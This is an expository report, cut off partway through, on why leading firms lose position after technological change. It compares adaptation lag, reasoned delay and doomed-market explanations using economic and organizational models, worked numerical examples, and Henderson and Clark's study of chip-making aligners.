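# Why leading firms fail when technology changes, and what their failures say about adaptation lag

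## Three explanations for why leading firms fall behind

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when a new technology arrives, and an entrant is a firm that first joins the market with the new technology. Incumbents adapt easily to many inventions, but occasionally a technology changes which skills, products or business models succeed. After such a change, called a technological discontinuity, leading firms often lose their position, sometimes to companies that did not exist a few years earlier.

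Leading firms that fall behind are seldom poor or badly informed. Vinokurova and Kapoor note in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2023) that Kodak accounted for 2 percent of all industrial research and development in the United States in the 1980s and still went bankrupt in 2012. More than 80 articles and books cover Nokia's trouble moving from simple phones to smartphones. Money, skilled engineers and early access to new technology should help a firm adapt when technology changes, and newcomers usually have less of all three.

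One explanation is based on routines, the repeated ways of working that an organization follows without deciding on them afresh each time, such as which customers the sales staff call first or what rate of return a project must promise before it gets money. Routines make a large firm reliable. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor's account of earlier research, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that large organizations survive by delivering consistent results, and that the processes behind this consistency also slow them down when their surroundings change. A firm slowed in this way suffers from adaptation lag, which means that it keeps using behaviour or beliefs that fitted a past environment after evidence that the environment has changed.

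### Where the idea of lag comes from

Biologists call it adaptive lag when an environment changes faster than a population can adapt by natural selection. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, trace the idea to the founders of the "modern synthesis", the twentieth-century union of Darwin's theory with genetics. Since 1988, many biologists have called adaptive lag "mismatch".

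The usual example is the human appetite for sugar. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* as an if-then rule: if there is sweet food, eat it immediately. When food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, people who followed the rule got their calories before the fruit was gone. Now that companies mass-produce sweet food, the same rule contributes to metabolic and heart disease. People don't have to learn it. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a study of twins, reports that most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweet tastes.

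Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, drew a general distinction from this example in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), whose title phrase comes from the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A fitness-maximizer would work out which action spreads its genes best in each new situation, while an adaptation-executer does what worked for its ancestors, whether or not it works now. Yudkowsky points out that someone who aimed to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. *Adaptation executors*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, adds that if taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which they do not. Writers on AI have since applied the distinction to trained models.

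Two cautions apply before anyone moves the idea to firms. The sugar story may be incomplete even in biology: *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that scarcity in the past is not enough to explain unhealthy eating today. A claim of mismatch also needs more parts than people usually supply. In the scheme of Griffiths and Bourrat, it needs a trait *P*, the actual environment *E*ₘ, a reference environment *E*ᵣ, and a measure of success *f*. The trait is mismatched if

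*f*(*P*, *E*ₘ) < *f*(*P*, *E*ᵣ),

that is, if it does worse here than it would there. For a firm, *P* might be a way of choosing projects, *E*ᵣ the market of twenty years ago and *f* profit. Unless someone can name the earlier market in which that particular routine paid, "the firm was stuck in its ways" is only another way to report that it failed.

Organisms also have faster ways to adjust than evolution. They adjust as they grow, and their bodies respond to changes within minutes. Firms can adjust quickly too, since managers can read a market report and change course the same month. So we can't assume that a firm will lag. Anyone who claims that it did has to show that it had faster ways to adjust and that they did not work.

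### The three explanations

Adaptation lag is one explanation for an incumbent's fall. A second is reasoned delay, in which the firm adopts the technology late, or never, because that is the better bet given what it can know and what it stands to lose. Griffiths and Bourrat describe a parallel in biology, a water flea that grows armour when it detects chemical traces of predators, in a pool that turns out to have none. The armour is wasted, but growing it in response to such traces is still a sound rule. Any animal or manager that must act on imperfect cues will make errors at a predictable rate, even in the environment to which it is adapted.

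The third explanation is that no response open to the firm would have preserved its position. This can be true alongside either lag or reasoned delay, because it concerns the outcome and they concern the firm's conduct. For example, a firm may keep following outdated routines in a business that nobody could have saved.

Some scholars group the explanations differently. Vinokurova and Kapoor find economic, organizational and cognitive explanations in the literature, all treated as sources of "inertia", including a lack of incentive to invest in a product that would reduce the firm's existing sales. This report classifies that lack of incentive as reasoned delay, because a firm that holds back when waiting makes financial sense is not executing an old adaptation.

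The basic facts of a firm's decline do little to explain why it fell behind. Marlow, an invented firm, makes mechanical scales for shops and has half the market. New competitors bring out electronic scales in year 0. Marlow launches its own in year 5, and by year 10 its share has fallen to a tenth of the market.

Suppose first that Marlow's managers believed shopkeepers would never trust a scale without a needle. From year 1, the sales staff reported that some customers had switched and were content. The managers showed adaptation lag by filing these reports and continuing to fund better needles.

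Suppose instead that the managers calculated the expected value of entering. In year 0, entry would have cost $60 million and secured a position worth $100 million if electronic scales won the market, and nothing if they did not. On the best evidence at the time, electronic scales had a 30 percent chance of winning. The expected value of entering was therefore 0.3 × 100 − 60 = −30, a loss of $30 million. Entry made sense only if that chance was above 60 percent. By year 4 sensors were cheap, entry cost $20 million, and the chance had risen to 90 percent. A follower's position was worth only $30 million, but the expected value was now 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7, a gain of $7 million, so Marlow entered. Both decisions were right when the managers made them, but the firm still lost its lead.

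Suppose instead that anyone could buy the parts of an electronic scale and assemble them in a shed, so prices collapsed. Two other old scale makers launched electronic scales in year 0 and spent heavily, but like Marlow, each ended with a tenth of the market. In that case, Marlow would have ended with the same share whatever year it entered.

In every version Marlow is five years late, so its lateness is no evidence for one explanation over another.

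Some mistaken beliefs count as lag and others don't, so the belief about needles has to be judged by a rule. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, drew attention to how managers' understanding of the world shapes what a firm learns to do. A manager who aims at profit but relies on a twenty-year-old picture of the customer will act much like one who follows an old rule without any aim. But every forecast rests on experience, and if every mistaken belief counted as lag, the explanation could never be proved wrong. A belief learned from past success therefore counts as lag if managers keep it despite contrary evidence that the firm already has. The belief about needles was a reasonable guess in year 0 but had become lag by year 3, when the firm had a drawer full of reports against it. Evidence that reached the sales office but not the board still counts as evidence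 the firm has, because how reports are passed up is one of the firm's routines.

### Five questions for each case

Five questions help to tell the explanations apart, and the table shows the answer to expect under each one. The last column describes a well-run firm in a doomed business, because that is the only case in which "no good option" has to explain the failure by itself.

| Question | Adaptation lag | Reasoned delay | No good option |
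|---|---|---|---|
| Did the firm foresee the change? | No, although its staff had the evidence; or yes, with no effect on what it did | Yes, with real doubt about timing or size; or no, because the evidence did not yet exist | Often yes |
| Did it spend on it? | Little, or a lot along old lines | Little at first, more as the odds improved | Perhaps a great deal, without rescue |
| Did its spending produce as much as entrants' spending? | Less | About as much | As much in working products, but with little profit |
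| Did it correct itself after bad results? | Late or never | Soon | Soon, without changing the outcome |
| Did its behaviour follow changes in its incentives? | No, or long afterwards | Yes | Yes, without changing the outcome |

Some of these answers are stronger than others. Foresight is weak evidence, because one department can forecast a change correctly while the rest of the company carries on as before. Heavy spending is evidence against the crude view that the firm did nothing, but the firm may have spent the money through its old routines.

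The results of the spending are more informative. Incentives can explain why an incumbent puts less money into a new technology than entrants do, but they less easily explain why it gets less from the same amount. If Marlow and an entrant each spend $10 million and Marlow's scale is worse, something in how Marlow works is a likely cause, though Marlow may have tried to build a harder product, or the entrant may be the one in twenty that got lucky.

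A single poor year is weak evidence of lag, since managers would be wrong to drop a sound plan because of it. Several bad results of the same kind, each followed by the same response, are much stronger evidence.

The question about incentives best distinguishes lag from reasoned delay. As long as no other firm sells electronic scales, most of the ones Marlow sells replace sales of its own mechanical scales. Economists call this cannibalization. Once entrants sell electronic scales, Marlow will lose those customers anyway, so it has much less reason to delay. Managers who were delaying to avoid cannibalization should then speed up. If Marlow continues at the same pace, cannibalization was probably not why they delayed.

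Showing that a firm had no good option takes more than an answer to any one of these questions. It requires looking at other firms, especially incumbents that moved early. If those incumbents kept their position, a good option existed, at least for firms like them.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Anyone who studies a failed firm already knows the outcome, and psychologists have measured two ways that such knowledge distorts judgment. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more likely than it was beforehand. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) looks back on Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, which began the research on this bias. The effect is less solid than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight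 is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. Two failed, and one succeeded, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

The evidence is stronger for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and everyone rated the decision to go ahead.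 The odds were the same in both cases, but those who read that it failed rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations lower, a large gap. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

Like those participants, a historian who knows that electronic scales won is likely to judge Marlow's calculation too harshly. The best protection is to rely on forecasts, budgets and minutes written before the outcome was known, which show what odds the managers gave and how they acted on them.

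It is still unclear which carmakers chose the right pace in moving to electric cars. By early 2026 Ford, General Motors, Stellantis, Volkswagen and others had booked about $55 billion in charges for cutting back their electric-car plans, according to *西方发起第二轮纯电竞争* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Ford alone took about $19.5 billion. Huxiu notes that the charges are mostly write-downs, cancelled projects and payments to suppliers, not losses on cars sold. Japanese firms had used their profits from hybrids to control the pace of their investment, and on these figures their caution looks wise. Yet in July 2026 International Business Times' *Toyota, Nissan and Honda Suffer Steep China Sales Declines* (2026) blamed the same companies' falling sales in China on their slow move to electric cars. These verdicts may both be right, since demand differs between markets, but a writer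 who looked only at Detroit would confidently reach the opposite conclusion about lateness from one who looked only at China.

The choice of cases can also mislead. In an article on the work of the organizational scholar Jerker Denrell, Stanford GSB (2004) explained that firms following a losing strategy either close or change course, so information about such strategies becomes scarce. Risky strategies in particular look better than they are, because the firms they ruined are no longer there to study. If twenty companies bet early on a new technology and sixteen of them disappear, an observer ten years later sees only the four that grew rich and a cautious incumbent in decline, and concludes that the incumbent should have been bold.

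Researchers who study fallen leaders often pick famous failures and look for what the firms had in common, without checking whether the survivors shared it. Suppose that 60 of 100 incumbents keep their old routines, 40 overhaul them, and 30 percent of each group fails. That makes 18 failures in the first group and 12 in the second. Someone who studies only the 30 failures will find that 18 had kept their old routines, and may well conclude that the routines caused the failures. But the routines made no difference, because both groups failed at the same rate. A researcher can see the mistake only by also counting the 42 firms that kept their routines and survived.

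## Economic and evolutionary models of delay

Marlow, the hypothetical scale maker, could be five years late because of habit or sound calculation, and there are formal models of both. In economic models, a firm works out which action is most profitable, and sometimes that is waiting. In evolutionary models, a firm repeats what has worked and looks for something new only when its results disappoint. Either kind of firm can fall behind its rivals, so the models are most useful for what else they predict.

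### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether an invention is worth more to a monopolist or to an inventor who serves a competitive industry. The monopolist gains only the difference between the profit from the new technology and the profit it already earns from the old one, while the inventor has no old profit to lose and gains the whole amount. Economists now call this the replacement effect, and it formalizes the claim that firms delay to avoid cannibalization.

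Suppose an incumbent's old product will earn 100 over the coming years. A new product would earn 120 in its place and cost 30 to develop. The incumbent would pay 30 to gain 20, so it declines. A newcomer that could earn the same 120 would pay the 30.

In Arrow's model, a monopolist has less incentive to invent a manufacturing process that cuts the cost of each unit from *c* to *c*′ than an inventor who would license it to a competitive industry. Economists call the invention drastic if a monopolist using it would charge less than *c*, so that nobody could compete using the old process. With a drastic invention, the inventor collects *P*′, the full monopoly profit at the new cost, while a monopolist that already earns *P* gains only *P*′ − *P*. If the cut is smaller, the inventor collects *c* − *c*′ on every unit the industry sells. The monopolist gains less than that on each unit it sells,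 and it sells fewer units because it restricts output to keep the price up.

The result depends on the monopolist being safe from newcomers' innovations. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and he wrote that if newcomers could break the monopoly with their own innovations, the firm was closer to the competitive case. The result also doesn't always carry over from cheaper processes to new products. Moresi and Schwartz (2023) note in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* that a monopolist can gain more than a newcomer would if the new product suits different tastes from the old one. If the incumbent in the example could sell both products to different customers and earn 140 in total, it would gain 40 and invest.

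### How a rival changes the sum

Suppose now that an entrant can launch the new product if the incumbent does not. The two firms would then compete and earn 40 each, which is more than the 30 the entrant must invest, so it would enter. If the incumbent can keep the entrant out by launching first, it earns 120 instead of 40. Investing is now worth 80 to the incumbent and costs 30, so it invests. The product and its cost are the same as before, but the incumbent can no longer count on its old profit of 100 if it does not invest.

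Early investment made to keep a rival from entering is called preemption. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out the general case in 1982, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reviews it along with the research that followed. In their model two firms compete for a patent on the new technology, and whichever spends more is certain to get it. Write *M* for the incumbent's profit if it wins and remains a monopolist, *D*₁ for its profit if it loses and must compete, and *D*₂ for the entrant's profit if the entrant wins. The incumbent will spend up to *M* − *D*₁ and the entrant up to *D*₂, so the incumbent outbids the entrant if

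*M* − *D*₁ > *D*₂, or equivalently *M* > *D*₁ + *D*₂.

The incumbent outbids the entrant if a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together. This is usually true because competition lowers prices, which shifts part of the profit to customers. Here, the monopoly earns 120 and the two competitors earn 40 each. The exception is a drastic invention, which makes the old product worthless. An entrant that gets it becomes a monopolist, so it will bid as much as the incumbent.

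Preemption works only if the firm that spends most wins the patent and the patent blocks every other way into the market. If the entrant can find another way in, the incumbent might earn 60 with the new product and 40 without it. Investing then gains it only 20, and it should decline even though the threat is real. If copying the new product costs almost nothing, competition drives the price down to cost and the incumbent loses its 100 whatever it spends.

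Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result also assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. In the example, an entrant with the patent would accept anything above 40 for it, and the incumbent would pay up to 80. Salant showed that if such sales are possible, entrants who can develop the technology more efficiently than the incumbent always win the race. An incumbent may therefore leave the inventing to others and buy what it needs. It would look slow to adapt if judged only by its own inventions, even though it kept its market.

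In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1982) modeled a patent race in which spending raises a firm's chance of success but does not guarantee it. In this model, the incumbent spends less than the entrant on drastic inventions, whereas in Gilbert and Newbery's model the two firms would bid the same. Reinganum argued that the incumbent also spends less on some inventions that are not drastic, where Gilbert and Newbery had it outbidding the entrant.

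A one-round version of the race shows why. Suppose the new product is drastic, so the winner earns 120 and the loser nothing. Each firm can pay 30 for a project with a 50 percent chance of success, and if both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. If neither succeeds, the incumbent keeps its 100.

When both firms take part, each wins with probability 0.375, and there is a 0.25 chance that both fail. The entrant can expect 0.375 × 120 = 45, which is more than the cost of 30, so it takes part. If the incumbent also takes part, it can expect 0.375 × 120 + 0.25 × 100 = 70. If it stays out, the entrant fails half the time and the incumbent can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. Taking part would gain the incumbent only 20, which is less than the cost of 30, so it stays out, even though it knows about the entrant and has a 50% chance of losing everything.

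The replacement effect applies again because the entrant would have failed half the time, and in those cases the incumbent's success only replaces a profit it would have kept. As the entrant's success becomes more certain, the incumbent has less profit to replace, and its incentive approaches the entrant's.

Gilbert describes a later model by Reinganum, with many challengers and a series of drastic inventions, in which the current leader invests less than each challenger. Leaders in such an industry tend to fall one after another, even though none of them has made a mistake. *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2017) presents a different model in which the firm with the larger share of the established market is also less likely to innovate first.

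The reversal has limits too. Gilbert reports that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, one can easily construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as an entrant. But the incumbent may still lose its position. If it spends twice as much as each of eight challengers, and every dollar is equally productive, it has a 20% chance of making the next breakthrough, while the challengers together have an 80% chance.

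### The value of waiting

A firm with no old profit to protect can also have good reason to hold back. Suppose a project costs 100 today and will return either 200 or 20, with equal chances. The expected return is 110, so investing now gains 10 on average. Suppose also that the firm will learn in a year which return to expect. If it waits, it can invest if the return will be 200 and decline if it will be 20. It then has a 50 percent chance of gaining 100 a year from now, which at a discount rate of 10 percent is worth 0.5 × 100 / 1.1, or about 45, today. That is more than the 10 it would gain on average by investing now, so the firm should wait even though the project is already worth investing in.

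All this assumes that the opportunity will still be there. If a rival may take it first, the 45 has to be multiplied by the chance that it remains open, and waiting is better as long as that chance is above 22 percent. If the opportunity is certain to remain but will be worth less to a latecomer, waiting is still better unless the good outcome falls from 200 to below 122. A firm can therefore be right to wait even if it expects to lose most of the gain by being late, provided the information is good enough.

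Balter, Huisman and Kort (2021) study a monopolist choosing when to invest in products that will soon be obsolete. The firm waits longer for favourable market conditions if only the product's life is short, but invests earlier and on a smaller scale if the chance to invest may also disappear. Rapid technological change can therefore justify either delay or haste, depending on whether it only shortens the product's life or also threatens the opportunity to invest.

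Waiting is pointless unless information arrives in the meantime. In *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change* (Schivardi and Schneider, 2008), an incumbent and a startup learn what the old and new technologies can do while they improve both. A firm is waiting in this sense only if it works on the new technology or studies firms that do. The records of a firm that was waiting should show what it wanted to find out.

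Moving later can also be more profitable. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe a market in which one firm launches a low-quality product early, while the other keeps developing, sells a better one later, and earns more. The early firm in their model may well be the incumbent, so it is not safe to assume that incumbents move last.

### Firms that follow routines

In all these models the firm considers its options from scratch, at least in principle. In the alternative that the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed in 1982, firms keep their routines while profits are satisfactory and search for better ones when profits are not. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, built on this idea and on earlier studies of how organizations decide. They argued that people in a firm mostly look for the procedure that fits the situation and seldom calculate the consequences of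 each choice.

Routines outlast the people who created them. Levitt and March point out that people who learn a routine receive the lesson of an experience without the experience itself. For example, a new salesperson learns to call on the largest customers first, but may never hear that the rule dates from a time when small customers could not afford the product. If small customers can now afford it, the salesperson cannot tell from the rule that it is out of date. A firm can therefore have an adaptation lag even when none of its staff is stubborn.

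According to Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, success reduces a firm's search for alternatives and raises its targets, while failure increases search and lowers targets. Lower targets can end the search too soon, so poor results may not be enough to make a firm adapt. Suppose an incumbent's annual profit falls from 100 to 40 after an entrant arrives. If its target is last year's profit, it falls 60 short in the first year and starts to search. In the second year it earns 40 again and meets its target, so it no longer has a shortfall to prompt further search.

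Managers can also explain a failure away. Levitt and March observe that a policy's supporters tend to read bad results as a sign that the firm has not pursued it vigorously enough. In other cases, staff may solve the immediate problem so well that nobody reconsiders the strategy. Levinthal and March give the example of an arms maker that responds to a shrinking American defence budget by selling the same weapons abroad. The sales help the firm, but they also reduce the pressure to make anything else.

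Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory of structural inertia is more about which firms survive than about how any one firm learns. Structural inertia is an organization's persistent resistance to changing its basic features. If rebuilding puts a firm's reliability at risk, competition will tend to remove firms that rebuild often and leave the inert ones, which are slow but reliable.

Inert firms can survive at a higher rate than flexible ones even if inertia is deadly when technology changes. Suppose firms of one type reorganize every year and have a 5 percent chance of failing each time. After 20 years, 36 percent of them are left. Firms of the other type never reorganize, and all survive until year 20, when a technological discontinuity destroys half of them. The inert firms have still done better, with 50 percent left. Someone who studied only year 20 would see inert firms collapsing and conclude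 that they should have been more flexible. If a discontinuity came every five years, only 6 percent of the inert firms would survive all four, and the flexible firms would do better.

### The competency trap

In what Levitt and March call a competency trap, a firm does well enough with an inferior procedure that it keeps using it, and so never gets enough practice with a better one to make switching worthwhile. A firm can fall into this trap just by preferring whatever is working best at the moment, even if it is neither lazy nor afraid of change.

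Suppose the old routine earns 10 each time the firm uses it. The new one earns 6 the first time and 1 more with each later use, up to 15.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New routine pays | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Running total compared with the old routine | −4 | −7 | −9 | −10 | −10 | −9 | −7 | −4 | 0 | +5 |

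A firm that follows current payoffs tries the new routine once, gets 6 instead of 10, and returns to the old one. It never learns that the new routine eventually yields 15. A planner who knows the whole schedule accepts the early losses, breaks even after nine trials, and gains 5 on every trial after that. If the planner discounts at 10 percent per trial, breaking even takes eleven trials.

Practice with the old routine makes the trap harder to escape. If the old routine improves until it yields 12, the new one surpasses it on its eighth trial instead of its sixth. Levinthal and March cite Ford, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T and then had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

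Firms do escape this trap, and Levitt and March note that the old routine is unlikely to last if the new one has much greater potential. A firm is more likely to be trapped if it learns quickly which routine to prefer, because it gives up on the new one after a single bad result, and less likely if it improves quickly at the new routine. In the example, managers could end the trap by insisting on five trials of the new routine, since even a short-sighted firm would choose it from the sixth onwards.

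The comparison with the planner is a little unfair, because real managers do not know the schedule of improvement in advance. Suppose they think the new routine may improve as shown or may stay at 6 forever, and they can tell which after two trials. If they will use one routine or the other 20 times, a routine that improves gains them 55 in total, and one that stays at 6 loses them 8 before they drop it. Trying it is worthwhile if the chance of improvement is above 8/63, or about 13 percent. Managers who put the chance at 5 percent are right not to try, although from outside they look like managers in a trap. To tell the two apart, a historian would need to know what odds the managers gave and whether they had grounds for them.

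### Where the predictions differ

Both families of models predict that an incumbent may be slow while its old product is profitable. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) suggests that much of what researchers have taken for inertia may be an effect of cannibalization. Looking at what a firm does when its situation changes helps distinguish inertia from cannibalization.

A threat from a rival is one such change. Suppose the entrant's plans become known a year before its launch, while the old product still earns 100. An incumbent that reasons, and that can keep the entrant out, invests that year because its gain from doing so has risen from 20 to 80. An incumbent that searches only after poor results does nothing that year, because profits are on target, and begins to search when its profit falls to 40. By then the entrant is established, and launching the new product would raise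 the incumbent's profit only to 60. An able new manager would therefore decline to pay 30 for a gain of 20.

A firm can miss its chance through adaptation lag and then have good reasons for staying out. A historian who read only the minutes of later meetings would find a careful calculation and wrongly call the whole episode reasoned delay. To avoid this mistake, the historian would need to examine what the firm decided, or failed to decide, when the threat first became credible.

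A model in which firms search only after failure does not easily explain why a firm would respond before its own profits fall, though a routine of copying rivals might. A firm that does not respond is harder to classify, because the incumbent in the uncertain race also knew about its rival and stayed out. Before treating inaction as lag, one has to ask whether investing could have kept the rival out and how likely the rival was to succeed.

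A quick response to a threat doesn't prove that the earlier delay was good for the firm. Gilbert quotes the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." In one of the models Gilbert reviews, managers put off new technology because adopting it is hard work for them, and they adopt it faster when competition makes bankruptcy more likely. They respond to incentives throughout, but until bankruptcy threatens, their incentives differ from the owners'.

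Changes in later payoffs can distinguish the explanations more clearly. If a firm will use a routine only eight more times, and the old one would bring in 80 and the new one 76, both a planner and a short-sighted learner stay with the old. If better training makes the new routine improve by 2 per trial instead of 1, with the same limit of 15, it would bring in 95 over the eight trials, and the planner switches. The learner doesn't, because the new routine would still bring in only 6 on the first trial, compared with 10 for the old. A subsidy of 5 on the first trial would make the learner switch at once, because it would raise the new routine's payoff to 11. If a firm ignores large future gains but reacts to small immediate ones, that is evidence of the trap, unless its managers had reason to doubt that the future gains were real.

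Replacement, preemption and waiting affect only how much a firm spends and when. If the firm also gets less for its money than its rivals do, its routines may be the reason. For instance, its engineers may keep looking for solutions where they found them last time.

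## Chip-making equipment: Henderson and Clark's product histories

Leading firms sometimes lose ground to new products that require almost no new science. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to launch a competitive one and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used technology licensed from RCA to enter the American market with such radios, and RCA had great difficulty matching them.

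Henderson and Clark (1990) explained such cases in *Architectural Innovation* by arguing that a firm's routines contain knowledge of how the parts of its product work together, and that a new product can make this knowledge wrong without anyone at the firm noticing. They argued that the usual distinction between incremental and radical innovation cannot explain these cases, because by that measure the changes were small and experienced firms should have handled them easily. They explored their idea through the history of one kind of chip-making machine.

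### Parts and links

Henderson and Clark distinguish a product's parts from its architecture, or how the parts work together. Each part is based on a core idea. In a room fan, for instance, the motor's core idea is to turn the blade with electricity. An innovation can change the core ideas, the links between parts, both or neither.

| | Core ideas stay the same | Core ideas change |
|---|---|---|
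| **Links stay the same** | Incremental innovation: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular innovation: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one |
| **Links change** | Architectural innovation: a portable fan | Radical innovation: central air conditioning |

The fan examples assume a company that makes large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden from view and insulated to keep it quiet. To make central air conditioning, this company would have to understand compressors and refrigerants, and it would see at once that it needed new experts. A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan. But the motor sits in the room with the blade, everything has to be smaller, and the weight of the housing may affect how well the blade works. The company knows almost everything it needs to about the parts, so it can easily believe it understands the whole product.

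Henderson and Clark acknowledge that the distinctions among the four types are matters of degree. An architectural innovation often begins with a change to one part, such as a reduction in size, which alters how that part affects the others.

### How knowledge of the links becomes habit

When a technology is new, designers disagree about what the product should look like. Early carmakers tried gasoline, electric and steam engines, and some steered with a tiller. Eventually an industry settles on a standard, which Henderson and Clark call a dominant design. Once carmakers had settled on gasoline, their engineers did not reconsider the choice with every new model. They competed by improving the parts, so they stopped learning about other ways to combine them.

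The firm's knowledge of the links between components then becomes part of its routines. Some of it shapes communication channels. The fan company's motor and blade groups report to the same supervisor and meet every week because the motor and the blade affect each other. Some of it shapes information filters. The control designers learn that they need to know the motor's power but not what it is made of, so they ignore news about materials. The rest shapes problem-solving habits. If engineers have always made fans quieter by adjusting the motor and its housing, they will look there first.

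These routines save time because nobody has to work out the reasons for them again. They also make it harder to notice when the links between parts change. If the company starts making portable fans, the motor and blade groups will keep meeting every week, but they may discuss the wrong things and not find out until the design fails.

Henderson and Clark give an example from the car industry of the 1970s, when a new kind of steel allowed thinner and lighter body panels. One carmaker's engineers used their traditional methods to design a hood in the new steel, and in tests it shook with the engine's vibrations. Investigation showed that the methods worked well for ordinary steel, although nobody knew quite why.

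Once an established firm notices the change, it must still learn how the parts of the new product interact, and work out which of its communication channels, information filters and habits to replace and which still work. A newcomer also has to learn about the new product, but it can organize itself around that product from the start.

### The aligner industry

Henderson and Clark studied photolithographic aligners, which are machines used to make chips. A manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and shines light on it through a patterned plate, the mask. The light changes the resist wherever it gets through, so the manufacturer can strip those areas away and use the remaining pattern to add or remove material. A chip may need twenty such layers, each precisely lined up with the one below. The aligner positions the mask and the wafer and exposes the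 resist to light. A better aligner prints finer lines, spoils fewer wafers or works faster.

The first commercial aligners, called contact aligners, pressed the mask against the wafer. This gave a sharp image but could damage the mask or dirty the wafer. Proximity aligners left a small gap between mask and wafer, which spoiled fewer wafers but blurred the mask's shadow. Scanners used mirrors to project an image of the mask across the wafer. Steppers projected it through a lens onto one area of the wafer at a time. A second generation of steppers had larger lenses and realigned the mask at each area. All five kinds use light, a mask and a mechanical system to hold everything in place, so Henderson and Clark class the four transitions between them as architectural.

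Henderson and Clark collected the development costs and sales of every product development project in the industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial aligner began, to 1986. Between March 1987 and May 1988 they also interviewed more than a hundred people, including, as far as possible, the senior design engineer on each project. They used internal company records where they could, and asked the people they had interviewed to correct the history they wrote of each firm.

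The table gives each leading firm's percentage of sales in each generation, added up over the whole period and adjusted for inflation.

| Firm | Contact | Proximity | Scanners | First steppers | Second-generation steppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobilt | 44 | – | under 1 | – | – |
| Kasper | 17 | 8 | – | 7 | – |
| Canon | – | 67 | 21 | 9 | – |
| Perkin-Elmer | – | – | 78 | 10 | under 1 |
| GCA | – | – | – | 55 | 12 |
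| Nikon | – | – | – | – | 70 |

No firm led in two generations of equipment. Perkin-Elmer sold 78 percent of scanners but only 10 percent of first-generation steppers, and GCA sold 55 percent of first-generation steppers but only 12 percent of the second generation. Henderson and Clark warn that all these machines were still on sale in 1986, which distorts the figures, especially for second-generation steppers because they were so new.

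The generations also overlapped. Perkin-Elmer launched its scanner in 1974, but chipmakers did not widely use proximity aligners until Canon's came out in the late 1970s. So Canon was not an established leader in proximity aligners when scanners arrived, and it still took second place in scanners. Perkin-Elmer and GCA are clearer examples of leaders that lost their position.

### Kasper and the gap

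Kasper Instruments, founded in 1968, was a small, profitable company that by 1973 supplied about half of the market for contact aligners. In five years its designers reduced the smallest feature the machines could print from fifteen microns (thousandths of a millimetre) to five. In 1973 Kasper also introduced the first contact aligner that could be switched to proximity mode, the next technology.

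The mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer was the most important part in the new proximity mode. A contact aligner uses this mechanism only while the operator lines up the mask and wafer. They touch during the exposure, which keeps them parallel, so the mechanism can be fairly crude. In proximity mode, it has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Its accuracy depends as much on how it fits into the rest of the machine as on its own design.

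Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of its product line and only slightly modified its old mechanism. Nearly half of the aligners it sold from 1974 on had a proximity mode, but customers seldom used it.

Some customers complained that the gap mechanism was inaccurate. When a mask and wafer are out of line, the cause may be the mechanism or distortion of the wafer during the customer's processing. Kasper believed that processing had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. It blamed processing again and spent very little time improving the mechanism. But if processing had been the main cause, customers should have had much the same trouble when using the same machines in contact mode.

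Kasper had another warning when Canon brought out its proximity aligner. A team at Kasper judged the machine by Kasper's own criteria, which came from its experience with contact aligners. The team did not consider the gap mechanism important, so it did not notice that Canon had redesigned it. It concluded that the machine was "merely a copy" of Kasper's.

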